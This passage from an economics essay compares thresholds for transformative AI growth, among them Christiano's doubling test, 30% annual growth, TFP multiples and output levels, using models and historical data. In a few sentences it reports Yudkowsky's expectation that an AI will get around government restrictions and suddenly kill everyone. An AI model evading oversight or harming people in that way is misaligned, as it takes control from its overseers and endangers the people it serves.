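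In a reply to the post, Christiano gave a simple model that shows when this would happen. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Let human output stay constant at 1, and let AI output, A, grow by a factor of m each year. The first one-year doubling begins when

1 + mA = 2(1 + A),

which gives A = 1/(m − 2).

If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1. Total output is then 2, and a year later it is 4, because AI output has grown to 3. Four years before the doubling begins, AI output is 1/81, so total output grows by a factor of 2/1.012, or 1.98, over those four years. This is just short of a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output is enough to make up the difference.

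| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins, relative to human output | Growth in total output over the previous four years | The same, if human output grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 200% | 2.85 times | 3.13 times |
| 3 times | 100% | 1.98 times | 2.19 times |
| 4 times | 50% | 1.50 times | 1.67 times |
| 10 times | 12.5% | 1.12 times | 1.26 times |

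The last two columns apply the stricter reading, and an economy passes if its figure is at least two. With human output growing by 3% a year, the dividing line is AI output growing about 3.2-fold a year. If AI output only doubles each year, total output never doubles within a year, because human output grows more slowly. One commenter on the post imagined this kind of growth leading to a one-year doubling in 2033, which can't happen in the model.

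This model can fail the test without a break in any trend because its acceleration is much steeper than Roodman's. Total output grows at a continuous rate of cA/(1 + A), where c is ln m. The effective B at each moment is the proportional rise in this rate divided by the proportional rise in output, which equals 1/A. It is 100 when AI output is 1% of human output and falls to 2 only when AI output reaches half of human output. Roodman's value of 0.55 came from a long history in which no new sector grew severalfold every year while the rest of the economy barely changed.

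An economy that narrowly passes the test gives people little more warning than one that narrowly fails. If human output grows 3% a year and AI output triples annually, total growth reaches 10% a year about two years before the one-year doubling begins. The gap is about 14 months if AI output quadruples annually. Only the tripling economy passes, but it gives less than a year's extra warning. On Roodman's curve, growth would reach 10% a year about 15 years before the one-year doubling begins.

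### How useful is AI before it can replace people?

When he wrote his reply, Christiano thought AI output was already more than tripling each year. His simple model therefore suggested that a four-year doubling would not come before a one-year doubling, and he relied on several complications to slow the growth.

The most important is that people and AI can complement each other, meaning that they produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Let total output be

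Y = (√H + √A)²,

where H is human output without AI and A is what AI would produce on its own. They are now good substitutes but not perfect ones. If A quadruples every year and H stays constant, output grows by a factor of 2.67 in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, and the economy passes easily. A could grow by as much as 5.6 times a year without the economy failing.

AI may be able to do short tasks while people are still needed for long ones. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that this kind of complementarity alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Other commenters thought complementarity would be too small to matter. One cited Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. But output could still double if AI did half of everyone's work almost instantly and people spent their time on the other half.

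Christiano also expected a shortage of computers to slow AI research, since twice as many researchers can't run twice as many large experiments on the same machines. Researchers also duplicate each other's work. Investment had driven much of AI's growth, and companies that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year can't keep multiplying their budgets.

He saw two main reasons takeoff might be faster. Few people work on AI research, so AI systems could speed it up once they did the work of millions of people, long before they could do the work of the billions in the whole economy. The value of adding more AI systems was also very low at the time and would probably rise as they improved, so AI's economic output could grow faster than the computing power behind it.

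Christiano raised his overall probability that takeoff would fail the test from about 30% to 40–50%. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the earlier figure as one in three. He now placed almost all the probability of a fast takeoff in futures close to the boundary, and had lowered his probability of a much more abrupt jump to below 10%.

He thought the result might also depend on how people value AI research. If AI earned tens of trillions of dollars a year before it became transformative, output would very likely pass the test. If it earned only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend on how much of the speculative investment in AI counted as output. The same growth could therefore count as a slow takeoff under one accounting method and a fast one under another.

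### What if output hardly changes until the end?

Yudkowsky doubted that early AI would affect output much under any accounting method. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he was willing to count an AI transforming the solar system within days as the first one-year doubling, and he was very confident that no four-year doubling would come before it. If that didn't count as output, neither doubling would happen.

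Yudkowsky's main argument is that government policy, rather than technology, is often what holds growth back. People can already design a vaccine in a day, but approving it takes far longer. Governments could increase output enormously by opening their borders and allowing more houses, but choose not to. Yudkowsky expected them to restrict early AI in the same way, until an AI became capable enough to get around them.

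He also denied that an AI with nearly all the technology of a decisive AI would have nearly as much effect. A nuclear reactor just below the critical point produces much less power than one just above it.

Christiano answered that even if some industries resist AI, it could still make many improvements, including better factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment. Some countries might refuse to build these, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He also expected AI systems to overtake human researchers around the time the systems' output matched people's, and he expected AI's impact to be doubling in roughly a year by then, not in weeks. He agreed that a very abrupt takeoff would be likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

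Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that slow takeoff requires too many things to go right: AI has to be useful enough to double the economy without leading to superintelligence within four years, people have to build that AI and find profitable uses for it, and regulators have to let them use it widely. He also counted a later one-year doubling as a requirement, but it isn't one if a four-year doubling is enough.

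The remaining conditions are demanding but not independent, because a technology that could double the economy would give companies and governments strong reasons to use it. Fast takeoff is also demanding, because AI that had barely affected output would have to double it in a year, despite all the equipment and construction this might require. It's also possible that neither slow nor fast takeoff happens. Christiano gave some probability to AI never producing explosive growth, and to a single power stopping growth before output doubled in four years.

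Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on a smaller prediction, that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. They struggled to turn the prediction into a bet because Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended.

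### Short timelines

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the AI Impacts study, expects the economy to fail the test. In the debate over Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views, he put the probability of fast takeoff at about 70% in the ordinary sense, but 85% by the doubling test. In the winter of 2024–25, he argued that recent progress had made failure more likely by bringing superintelligence closer. He also objects more generally to using output to measure AI's impact.

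Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence would make world output double in a year or less. For takeoff to count as slow, weaker AI would therefore have to spread widely enough to double output first. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there may not be enough time for that.

The arithmetic supports him when growth is still close to 3%. Suppose the one-year doubling begins in exactly four years. If output grows by 3% in the first year, it has to grow by an average of 25% a year over the next three to double before then. After two years at 3%, it has to average 37% a year over the remaining two. After three years at 3%, it has to grow by 83% in the fourth.

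But this assumes that output starts doubling every year almost as soon as superintelligence arrives. A superintelligent system might still need years to build factories and power stations, or to persuade governments to let it. If superintelligence arrived in three years, and output then grew by 50% a year for two years before doubling in a single year, takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, even if AI had hardly affected output before superintelligence arrived.

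## Should the threshold be a growth rate or a level of output?

The main thresholds all specify how fast the economy must grow, not how large it must become, although Karnofsky compared AI with farming and industry because of how much they had changed the world. The same technology can meet one kind of threshold and miss the other, especially if AI makes the world much richer and growth then slows again.

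### One-off gains and lasting ones

Economists distinguish between a level effect, which raises output once, and a growth effect, which raises the growth rate for good or at least for a long time. Suppose world output would grow by 3% a year without AI, and AI multiplies it by M:

Y(t) = M × Y₀ × 1.03^t.

If M rises from 1 to 10 and stays there, output ends up ten times as large as it would have been, but it grows by 3% a year both before and after the change. Growth stays higher only if M keeps rising.

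Erdil and Besiroglu use a toy model to show how large M could be. Production requires many different tasks, and AI makes some of them so cheap that people can have as much of them as they like. Workers and equipment then move to the remaining tasks, which are a fraction f of the total. Output rises by a factor of

M = f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is again a negative number that is further from zero when tasks are harder to substitute for each other. If AI takes over 90% of tasks and ρ is −1, then M is 0.1^(−2), or 100. People do ten times as much of each remaining task, and having plenty of everything else makes that work ten times as valuable.

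Automating half of all tasks raises output fourfold at the same ρ. This is twice the gain from the formula that Benjamin Jones and Davidson debated, which assumed workers stay at their original tasks. The gain from moving workers doesn't depend on ρ, so in this model automating 90% of tasks always raises output at least tenfold.

Real gains would be smaller, because AI systems need computers. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI could supply nine times as much work as people do on each task, full automation would raise output only tenfold. They estimated that all the computing hardware then in existence could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

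### What keeps growth high

Aghion, Jones and Jones found in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, a one-time increase in the share of research that machines do raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Ideas arrive faster for a while, but the long-run pace still depends on the human researchers doing the remaining tasks.

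The result depends on how well tasks substitute for each other. In a model where each task keeps a fixed share of costs, the same one-time increase would raise growth permanently. If tasks were even better substitutes, accumulating machines would cause explosive growth without further automation. That has not happened, which is one reason Aghion and colleagues prefer to assume that tasks are poor substitutes.

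Growth can also stay higher if automation continues. Suppose machines take over a fixed fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. By the formula for M, the gain then grows at a rate of

θ(1 − ρ)/(−ρ).

With ρ at −1, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year sustains growth of about 2% a year without any other technical progress, as long as investment keeps up. In a simulation with 2% growth of this kind, people eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income. This growth is a long series of small, one-time increases in the level of output, and it ends when automation stops.

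Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found a similar pattern in American history. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if machines had improved as fast as they did. TFP rose to about 2.4 times its 1950 level, but without new automation it would have risen by only about 12%. The estimate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic".

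Full automation removes the human bottleneck, so growth can keep rising. In Jones and Tonetti's projections, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but this happens only when machines take over the last human tasks. Charles Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these "weak links", which delays the large gains.

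Economists disagree about whether full automation is necessary or sufficient for explosive growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a recent model by Davidson and colleagues allows growth to explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that better AI can't sustain accelerating progress in AI research unless it also becomes cheaper to run. Otherwise the number of AI systems doing research stays fixed while new ideas get harder to find.

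### A tenfold rise at different speeds

A one-time increase in the level of output can still meet a growth threshold while it is happening. Suppose AI helps make the world economy ten times as large as it is now, after which growth returns to 3%. The average growth rate during that expansion depends on how long it takes.

| Time taken | Average annual growth | Final output, as a multiple of what 3% growth would have produced |
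|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 4.7% | 2.3 |
| 20 years | 12% | 5.5 |
| 10 years | 26% | 7.4 |
| 5 years | 58% | 8.6 |

If the tenfold rise takes 50 years, annual growth is far below Cotra's range. If it takes ten years, growth is within her range but below Davidson's threshold, and if it takes five, growth is well above both. Growth averages more than 30% a year only if the rise takes less than 8.8 years.

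Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a one-time 100-fold increase in output would probably bring explosive growth unless it took much longer than a decade. Annual growth would average 30% if the increase took 17.6 years, and about 17% if it took 30.

Growth will probably be uneven, which makes a growth-rate threshold easier to pass. If output rises tenfold in ten years but grows by only 10% in each of the first three and last three years, it has to grow by an average of 54% a year in the four years between. The economy would pass Davidson's test during that period, even though its growth averaged 26% a year over the decade. Whether that is enough depends on how long the threshold requires fast growth to last.

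The Industrial Revolution transformed living standards without world growth ever reaching 10% a year. World output has grown by an average of 3% a year since 1900, which adds up to about a 41-fold increase. At 30% a year, the same increase would take about 14 years. If AI repeated the Industrial Revolution at its original pace, it would be transformative by Karnofsky's definition, but growth would never come close to 20% a year.

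### Setting a level instead

A threshold could instead count AI as transformative if it is able to double the economy. Forecasters would then not have to wait for firms to adopt the technology. But someone would have to estimate how much AI could raise output if people used it fully, and economists disagree about that. AI that was infinitely productive at half of all tasks would fail the test under Benjamin Jones's assumptions but pass it under Davidson's. Cotra's version, in which the economy more than doubles within four years, is a growth threshold because it has a time limit.

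Another option is to require output to reach some multiple of what it would have been without AI. Economists often describe AI's effects this way, which makes their forecasts hard to compare with Davidson's. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years with claims that it could raise world growth above 30% a year. Acemoglu's 2% is a difference in the level of GDP, equivalent to about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Measured as a level, ten years of 30% growth would make output about ten times as large as ten years of 3% growth.

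*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a figure from Jones and Tonetti's work, apparently from an earlier draft, that also describes a level of output. It puts output 4% higher by 2040, which is equivalent to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year from 2026.

A threshold measured against the trend without AI is hard to apply because nobody can observe that trend. Korinek and colleagues could say that AI raised GDP by 32% in their extreme scenario because they ran their model with and without it. In the real world, people would have to guess. Suppose output rises tenfold over 50 years. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, output is 2.3 times what it would have been without AI. But Davidson's central estimate is a 40% chance that growth falls to about 1.4% by 2100. If growth without AI had been that low throughout, output would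 be five times what it would have been. The economy would pass a threshold of three times the trend in the second case but not in the first, although observed output is the same in both.

The guess about trend growth matters less when output rises quickly. If output rises tenfold in ten years, it ends up 7.4 times as high as it would have been with 3% annual growth, and 8.7 times as high as with 1.4%.

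Setting the threshold at a fixed level of output avoids the guesswork, but ordinary growth eventually reaches it. At 3% a year, the economy grows tenfold in 78 years. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, the historian Ian Morris says another century of 3.5% growth would make the world economy about 30 times bigger. He thinks even this implies transformative change, because there aren't enough resources to make 30 times as much of what we have now.

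Measuring output against a trend stops ordinary growth from counting, but a small increase in growth will still cross the threshold if it lasts long enough. If AI raised annual growth from 3% to 4%, output would be twice its old trend after 72 years. A deadline would exclude this case, but it would also make the output threshold equivalent to a threshold for average growth. For example, reaching twice a 3% trend within ten years requires average growth of 10.4% a year.

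### How spending shares hold growth down

Both kinds of threshold can miss enormous improvements in technology, because of the cost disease that Benjamin Jones described. Dietrich Vollrath, another economist who reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, illustrated it with an economy that makes two products. Productivity grows by 50% a year for product A and by 10% for product B. Total productivity growth is the average of the two, weighted by how much people spend on each. As A gets cheaper, people buy more of it but spend less on it in total. Its weight shrinks, so total growth falls towards 10%.

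The speed of the fall depends on how readily people switch between the products. Suppose they start by spending equally on both, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so a 1% fall in A's relative price raises its relative quantity by only about 0.5%. Each year, A's price relative to B's falls to 1.1/1.5, or 73%, of its previous level. Spending on A relative to B therefore falls to the square root of 0.73, or 86%, of its previous level.

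| Year | A's share of spending | Growth in total productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 32% | 23% |
| 10 | 17% | 17% |
| 20 | 4% | 12% |
| 30 | 1% | 10% |

If labour and capital stay constant, output grows at the same rate as productivity. This economy therefore starts at Davidson's threshold and falls below Cotra's range within eight years, although neither technology slows down. For growth to stay at 30%, productivity in the slowest essential product would have to grow by 30% a year.

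If B doesn't improve, progress in A raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose productivity in A doubles every year. After ten years it is 1,024 times as high, but total output is only 3.8 times as large and can never exceed four times its starting level. This limit equals the gain from automating half of all tasks.

A threshold based on the level of output doesn't solve the problem. A tenfold improvement in A alone would multiply output by 2.3, and a 10,000-fold improvement would multiply it by 3.9. Both would meet a threshold of doubling the economy but not one of multiplying it by five.

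Vollrath pointed out that when refrigerators get cheaper, people take a holiday or a class rather than buy more refrigerators, so manufacturing's share of output has fallen even though its productivity has risen faster than that of services. Jones and Tonetti found the same pattern with computers. Computing power has increased enormously since 2000, but computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3, at which infinitely productive computers would raise output by only about 1.3% if they took over no new tasks and everything else stayed the same.

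This assumes that products remain poor substitutes. If people kept spending half their money on each product, growth in Vollrath's example would stay at 30%, and if they switched more readily to whatever was cheapest, growth would rise towards 50%. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected AI's effects on 65 American industries and found that the drag is small if demand shifts easily enough between industries or if workers and capital can move freely. They estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. The thresholds require a much larger change, so their result doesn't show that the drag would stay small at 30% growth.

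Davidson pointed to catch-up growth, as he had with Benjamin Jones. Average world income is about a sixth of the American average, so output could rise sixfold before demand became a problem. Vollrath accepted this as a good counterargument. He thought demand would eventually limit productivity, but possibly not until productivity was 100 or 1,000 times as high as today. He also agreed that people might never tire of better health, and that entirely new products could keep growth high for a while.

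He still put the probability of explosive growth at about zero for output, but at perhaps 20% for productivity. The estimates differ partly because people might use higher productivity to work less. If productivity rose by 30% and people used 23% less labour and capital, output wouldn't change. People would be much better off, but neither the growth rate nor the level of output would show it.

Both kinds of threshold can also miss the dangers of AI. Charles Jones notes that although weak links slow the benefits of AI, they may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can damage the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman at programming might help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory well before it did much for economic growth.

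### Speed of disruption or size of change

A growth threshold is more useful than an output threshold to people who have to prepare for disruption. If output rises tenfold over 50 years, much of the adjustment can happen as older workers retire and younger ones train for different jobs. If it takes five years, mostly the same workers have to change jobs, and a single government may have to rewrite the tax system and get power stations built in that time. A threshold of 30% a year distinguishes the five-year case from the 50-year one without an estimate of what would have happened without AI, because 30% is far above any plausible trend.

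Someone who wants to know how rich the world will become should use a level. With a constant population, a tenfold rise in output would make average income ten times as high, whether it took five years or 50. A level is also better for judging whether AI has changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The level should come with a date and a range of estimates for output without AI, because if the change took decades, the answer could depend on which trend without AI was assumed.

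## How long must fast growth last to count?

Davidson's main definition of explosive growth sets no minimum period, so a single year of growth above 30% would count, but the version he uses for his probability estimates requires more than ten years. The difference is large because one year of 30% growth makes an economy 1.3 times as large, while ten years make it almost 14 times as large.

Erdil and Besiroglu require only one year of fast growth and count a temporary surge, although the minimum in Besiroglu's debate with Clancy was a decade. Wladawsky-Berger's summary gives no number of years for the productivity threshold. Requiring a "sustained" rise leaves the duration unclear, because three years and thirty could both qualify.

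A doubling criterion specifies a period. For example, output that doubles in four years grows by an average of 18.9% a year. Only total growth over the period matters, so a shorter burst can meet the criterion if it is strong enough.

| Growth in each of four years | Output at the end, as a multiple of the start | Any year at 30% or more? | Doubles in four years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 1.42 | Yes | No |
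| 18.9% every year | 2.00 | No | Yes |
| 26%, 26%, 26%, 0% | 2.00 | No | Yes |
| 30%, 30%, 30%, 3% | 2.26 | Yes | Yes |

The first economy passes a one-year test of 30% growth, but after four years it is only 26% larger than if it had grown by 3% every year. The second economy never grows by 30% in a year, yet it ends up much larger than the first. The fourth economy's output has more than doubled by the end of the third year, to 2.2 times its starting level.

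### Making up lost ground

Recovery from a war or a slump can also produce a year of very fast growth, because an economy can grow without new capacity by reopening factories, repairing railways and rehiring people who already know their jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore compare output with its previous peak.

Economists who study ordinary growth have had to deal with both short booms and recoveries. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched the records of 106 countries for periods when growth sped up and stayed fast. An episode had to meet three conditions:

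- Output per head grows by at least 3.5% a year over an eight-year period. This leaves out countries that merely stop shrinking, and most short booms.
- Growth is at least two percentage points faster than in the equivalent period before. This leaves out countries that were already growing fast and simply continued.
- Output per head at the end is at least as high as its peak before the episode. This leaves out pure recoveries.

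The eight-year period has eight annual figures, so it covers seven years of growth. Hausmann and colleagues fitted a trend line through all eight figures, so the result doesn't depend only on the first and last years. A country could have one bad year and still qualify.

A country can meet the condition about the earlier peak even if nearly all of its growth was recovery. If output per head falls by 20% and then grows by 3.5% a year for seven years, it finishes about 2% above its old peak, which is enough to pass. Five of the 12 European episodes began in the 1950s, when, as Hausmann and colleagues note, the region was recovering from the Second World War. Their data start in 1950, so they couldn't compare those countries' output with its pre-war peak. Erdil and Besiroglu's version is stricter because the whole 30% has to come on top of the previous peak.

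Hausmann and colleagues found 83 episodes that began between 1957 and 1992. They call their cut-offs "defensible, but admittedly arbitrary", and they tried others. They found 125 episodes with a five-year period but only 37 with a ten-year period. Raising the minimum growth rate from 3% to 4% had a smaller effect, cutting the number from 90 to 68. The comparison isn't quite fair, because doubling the period is a bigger change than raising the rate by a third, but it shows that the choice of duration can matter at least as much as that of growth rate.

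Requiring fast growth to last a long time doesn't protect against bad data. The largest acceleration on the list is Haiti's from 1990, when output per head supposedly grew by 12.7% a year, but the World Bank's figures for the same years show it shrinking by 5% a year. A bet or law that uses a growth threshold should therefore name the data source as well as the number of years.

### Booms that end

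Even eight years of fast growth is a poor predictor of growth over the next ten. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of their episodes through the following decade. Output per head shrank in 16, grew by less than 2% a year in another 16, and kept growing by 2% or more in the other 37, just over half. Accelerations that followed an external shock, such as a jump in the price of a country's exports, tended not to last, while economic reform was more often followed by lasting growth.

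Aizenman and Spiegel (2007), in *Takeoffs*, use "takeoff" differently from Christiano, to mean a country's escape from stagnation. They looked for five-year periods in which output per head grew by less than 1% a year, then checked whether growth exceeded 3% for at least five years within the following decade. This happened after 54% of the 241 periods of stagnation. Only 46% of the takeoffs lasted eight years or more, so an eight-year test would exclude many booms that pass a five-year test.

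Takeoffs were less likely to last in countries that depended heavily on commodities, perhaps because a fall in prices could end the growth. They were more likely to last in countries with large service sectors. An AI boom could have a similar weakness if much of the growth came from building data centres, because that growth would stop once companies had built all they wanted.

Requiring fast growth to be permanent is too strict. Aizenman and Spiegel report that the economist William Easterly looked for countries that had moved from roughly zero growth to permanent, stable growth above 1.5% and found only nine among 127. Forecasters couldn't use such a requirement for AI, because nobody could ever confirm that it had been met.

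The method for dating the end of a boom also affects how long the boom seems to last. Aizenman and Spiegel end a takeoff in the first year when average growth since its start falls below 3%. Suppose the threshold were 30% instead, and output grew by 50% a year for five years and then by 3% a year. The average since the start would stay above 30% for three more years, so the boom would appear to have lasted eight years instead of five.

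### A rule for 20% or 30% growth

The rule for ordinary accelerations nearly works with 30% in place of 3.5%, but its requirement that growth rise by two percentage points becomes too strict when scaled up in proportion. Two points is a little over half of 3.5%, and the same fraction of 30% is about 17 points. On Roodman's curve, when growth over the past three years first averages 30%, it averaged 20% over the three years before that. The economy would fail the test at that moment because growth had risen smoothly, by only ten points. A threshold of 20% or 30% already guarantees a large acceleration, so the extra condition is unnecessary.

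The remaining conditions fit into one formula. Let P be the highest annual output the world has reached up to some starting year, g the required growth rate and n the number of years. Fast growth counts if output n years later is at least

(1 + g)^n × P.

Setting g to 30% and n to one gives Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. If g stays at 30% and n rises to three, output must reach 2.2 times its old peak. With g at 20% and n at four, it must reach 2.07 times the old peak, so these last two versions both require slightly more than a doubling. Recovering from a fall in output doesn't help an economy meet the threshold, because only growth above the old peak counts.

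A single year of enormous growth could still satisfy this rule. If output grew by 120% and then stayed flat for two years, growth would average just over 30% a year and pass the three-year test. Requiring growth of at least 10% in every year would exclude this case, but it would also exclude a boom interrupted by a brief recession. It seems better to accept the single year, since a world that more than doubled its output in twelve months and kept the gain would have changed substantially.

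### The cost of waiting

The eight-year test that Hausmann and colleagues used may be too long for growth of 30% a year. In their typical episode, a country ended up almost 40% richer than it would have been without the acceleration. Eight years of 30% growth would multiply output by 8.2, which is 6.4 times what 3% growth would have produced. Most of the change might be over before anyone could confirm that fast growth had lasted. A boom that ended after seven years would fail an eight-year test at 30%, even though the economy would be more than six times its original size.

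The table shows how long after the current growth rate reaches 30% each requirement would be met. In one case, growth jumps overnight from 3% to 30% and stays there. In the other, it follows Roodman's curve.

| Period over which growth must average 30% | Wait after an overnight jump | Growth in output during the wait | Wait on Roodman's curve | Growth in output during the wait | Growth rate by then on Roodman's curve |
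|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1.3 times | 0.5 years | 1.1 times | 33% |
| 3 years | 3 years | 2.2 times | 1.4 years | 1.5 times | 39% |
| 8 years | 8 years | 8.2 times | 3.2 years | 3.2 times | 64% |

The waits are shorter on Roodman's curve because very fast growth at the end raises the average for the whole period. A rule that required growth above 30% in each of eight separate years would be impossible to meet on that curve, because output becomes infinite 6.9 years after growth reaches 30%.

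The right length also depends on how easily ordinary ups and downs could produce the same figures. A country's output per head can grow by 3.5% in one year for many reasons, so Hausmann and colleagues needed a long period to separate a real change from luck. The recent rise in annual American productivity growth, from about 1.5% to 2.2%, poses the same problem because a few unusual years could explain it. Syverson argues that the longer the acceleration continues, the more plausible it becomes that AI is an important cause.

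Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* reports that world growth in recent generations has generally ranged from slightly below zero to about 7% a year. One year in which output rose 30% above its previous peak would therefore be strong evidence that something extraordinary had happened, though not that it would continue. A government should start responding after that year, because it can reverse most early measures if growth falls back. For settling a forecast about transformative AI, three years at 30% is a reasonable compromise, because it excludes a single freak year and the economy has only slightly more than doubled by the end.

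### How long could such growth continue?

Requiring fast growth to last a long time would also be pointless if growth at that speed could not last more than a few years. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a short summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, notes that earlier accelerations, such as the one that farming brought, probably did not last very long, and that an AI boom might also end almost as soon as it started.

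After farming began, growth rates rose by a factor of about 30 before slower population growth held them back. In the full review, Erdil and Besiroglu use this single bottleneck to estimate, roughly, a 40% chance that another would appear before growth rates rose tenfold again. One case is very little to base a probability on, and they lower the figure considerably after looking at particular resources.

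Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand 67-fold, which Erdil and Besiroglu round to roughly 100-fold. If each unit of output always needed the same amount of land and energy, growth of 30% a year would use up the land in about 16 years and the energy in about 26. Growth of 20% a year would take 23 and 38 years.

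Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that these limits would allow explosive growth if the move to full automation took 20 years or less. A hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26% a year, so growth would exceed 30% in some years only if it were uneven. Using resources more efficiently would prolong growth at this speed only briefly. Halving the land needed per unit of output would let the economy double once more, which takes only 2.6 years at 30% growth.

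Karnofsky considers a much more distant limit, set by the number of atoms in our galaxy. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. By the same reasoning, he finds that growth could last at most about 250 years at 100% a year, and at most 20 years if the economy doubled every month. Growth of 30% a year would reach the limit after roughly 600 years.

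Some readers objected that people can keep improving the quality of life without using more materials, and Karnofsky answered them in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. In the original essay, he had allowed that technology might one day support that much economic activity per atom, but thought it would require a radical transformation of society. For fast growth, his limit is probably far too generous, because nobody could travel more than 250 light years in 250 years, which would put almost all of the galaxy's atoms out of reach.

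Both sets of limits allow three, eight or ten years of 30% growth, but they allow far less time at the speeds Hanson predicted. If output doubled every month and needed land and energy in proportion, it would fill the habitable land in about six months and use all the available sunlight in ten months, so the boom could be over within a year. A test that required several separate years of growth above 30% would miss such a boom, even if output stayed at 67 times its old level, but a test of total growth over three years from the previous peak would easily count it.

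## Do the thresholds pick out the same futures?

Five invented paths for world output show where the thresholds agree and where they don't. In each, the economy starts at 3% growth a year.

- Steady 7%: growth rises to 7% a year and stays there.
- Steady 15%: growth rises to 15% a year and stays there.
- Acceleration: growth follows Roodman's hyperbolic curve, with B at 0.55.
- One-year boom: output grows by 31% in one year, then by 3% a year again.
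- Sudden jump: growth is 3% in one year and 150% in the next, and stays at 150%.

The productivity column uses continuous rates. It assumes that capital earns a third of income, that investment has caught up and that the workforce grows by 1% a year.

| Path | Time for output to double | Most that output grows in any four years | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 7% | ln 2 / ln 1.07 = 10.2 years | 1.07⁴ = 1.31 times | (6.77% − 1%) × ⅔ = 3.8% |
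| Steady 15% | ln 2 / ln 1.15 = 5.0 years | 1.15⁴ = 1.75 times | (13.98% − 1%) × ⅔ = 8.7% |
| Acceleration | 19.5 years at first, then less each time | No limit | Keeps rising |
| One-year boom | 15.3 years | 1.31 × 1.03³ = 1.43 times | High for one year only |
| Sudden jump | ln 2 / ln 2.5 = 0.76 years | 2.5⁴ = 39 times | (91.6% − 1%) × ⅔ = 60% |

The results below use 1% as the historical rate of TFP growth and 20% as the bottom of Cotra's range. They also use the stricter reading of Christiano's test, which requires the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling begins.

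| Path | TFP growth at 3–5 times its average, sustained | Growth of 20–30% or more | Growth above 30% in some year | Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 7% | Yes, at the lower end | No | No | Never settled |
| Steady 15% | Yes | No | No | Never settled |
| Acceleration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| One-year boom | No | For one year | Yes | Never settled |
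| Sudden jump | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails |

Only the accelerating economy passes every test. The sudden jump fails Christiano's test because output grew by only about 13% in the four years before it. But that test is about whether growth gives advance warning, and an economy that grows 39-fold in four years is clearly transformative.

The economy that grows at a steady 15% a year is the most awkward case. After 25 years it is 33 times its original size, but its growth rate has never reached Cotra's range. Christiano's test still gives no result, because output always takes about a year too long to double.

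The one-year boom meets Davidson's main definition of explosive growth, even though an economy growing steadily at 7% overtakes the boom economy in the seventh year. After ten years, output is 1.97 times its starting level with steady growth and 1.71 times with the boom. Davidson's stricter ten-year definition excludes the boom.

The 7% economy meets only the TFP threshold, and only if capital's share of income is low enough. If capital earns a third of income, TFP grows at 3.8 times the historical rate. If AI replaced enough workers to raise capital's share above about 48%, the same output growth would need TFP growth of less than three times the historical rate. The economy would then meet none of the thresholds, despite doubling every ten years.

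### When the number matters

On the accelerating path, starting from 3% growth, the economy reaches the thresholds in this order:

| Threshold | Years from the start |
|---|---|
| TFP growth at three times its average | 28 |
| TFP growth at five times its average | 40 |
| 20% growth | 52 |
| First four-year doubling complete | 53 |
| 30% growth | 55 |

The productivity threshold comes decades before the others, so choosing it would greatly change a forecast. But the last three come within about three years of one another, so the choice among them matters little to a forecaster who expects growth to keep accelerating.

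The choice of threshold matters much more if growth reaches the lower one but not the higher one. On Roodman's curve, growth takes about six years to go from 15% to 30%, so people using those two thresholds would disagree for at most six years about whether AI was transformative. They would disagree permanently if something stopped growth from rising past 15%.

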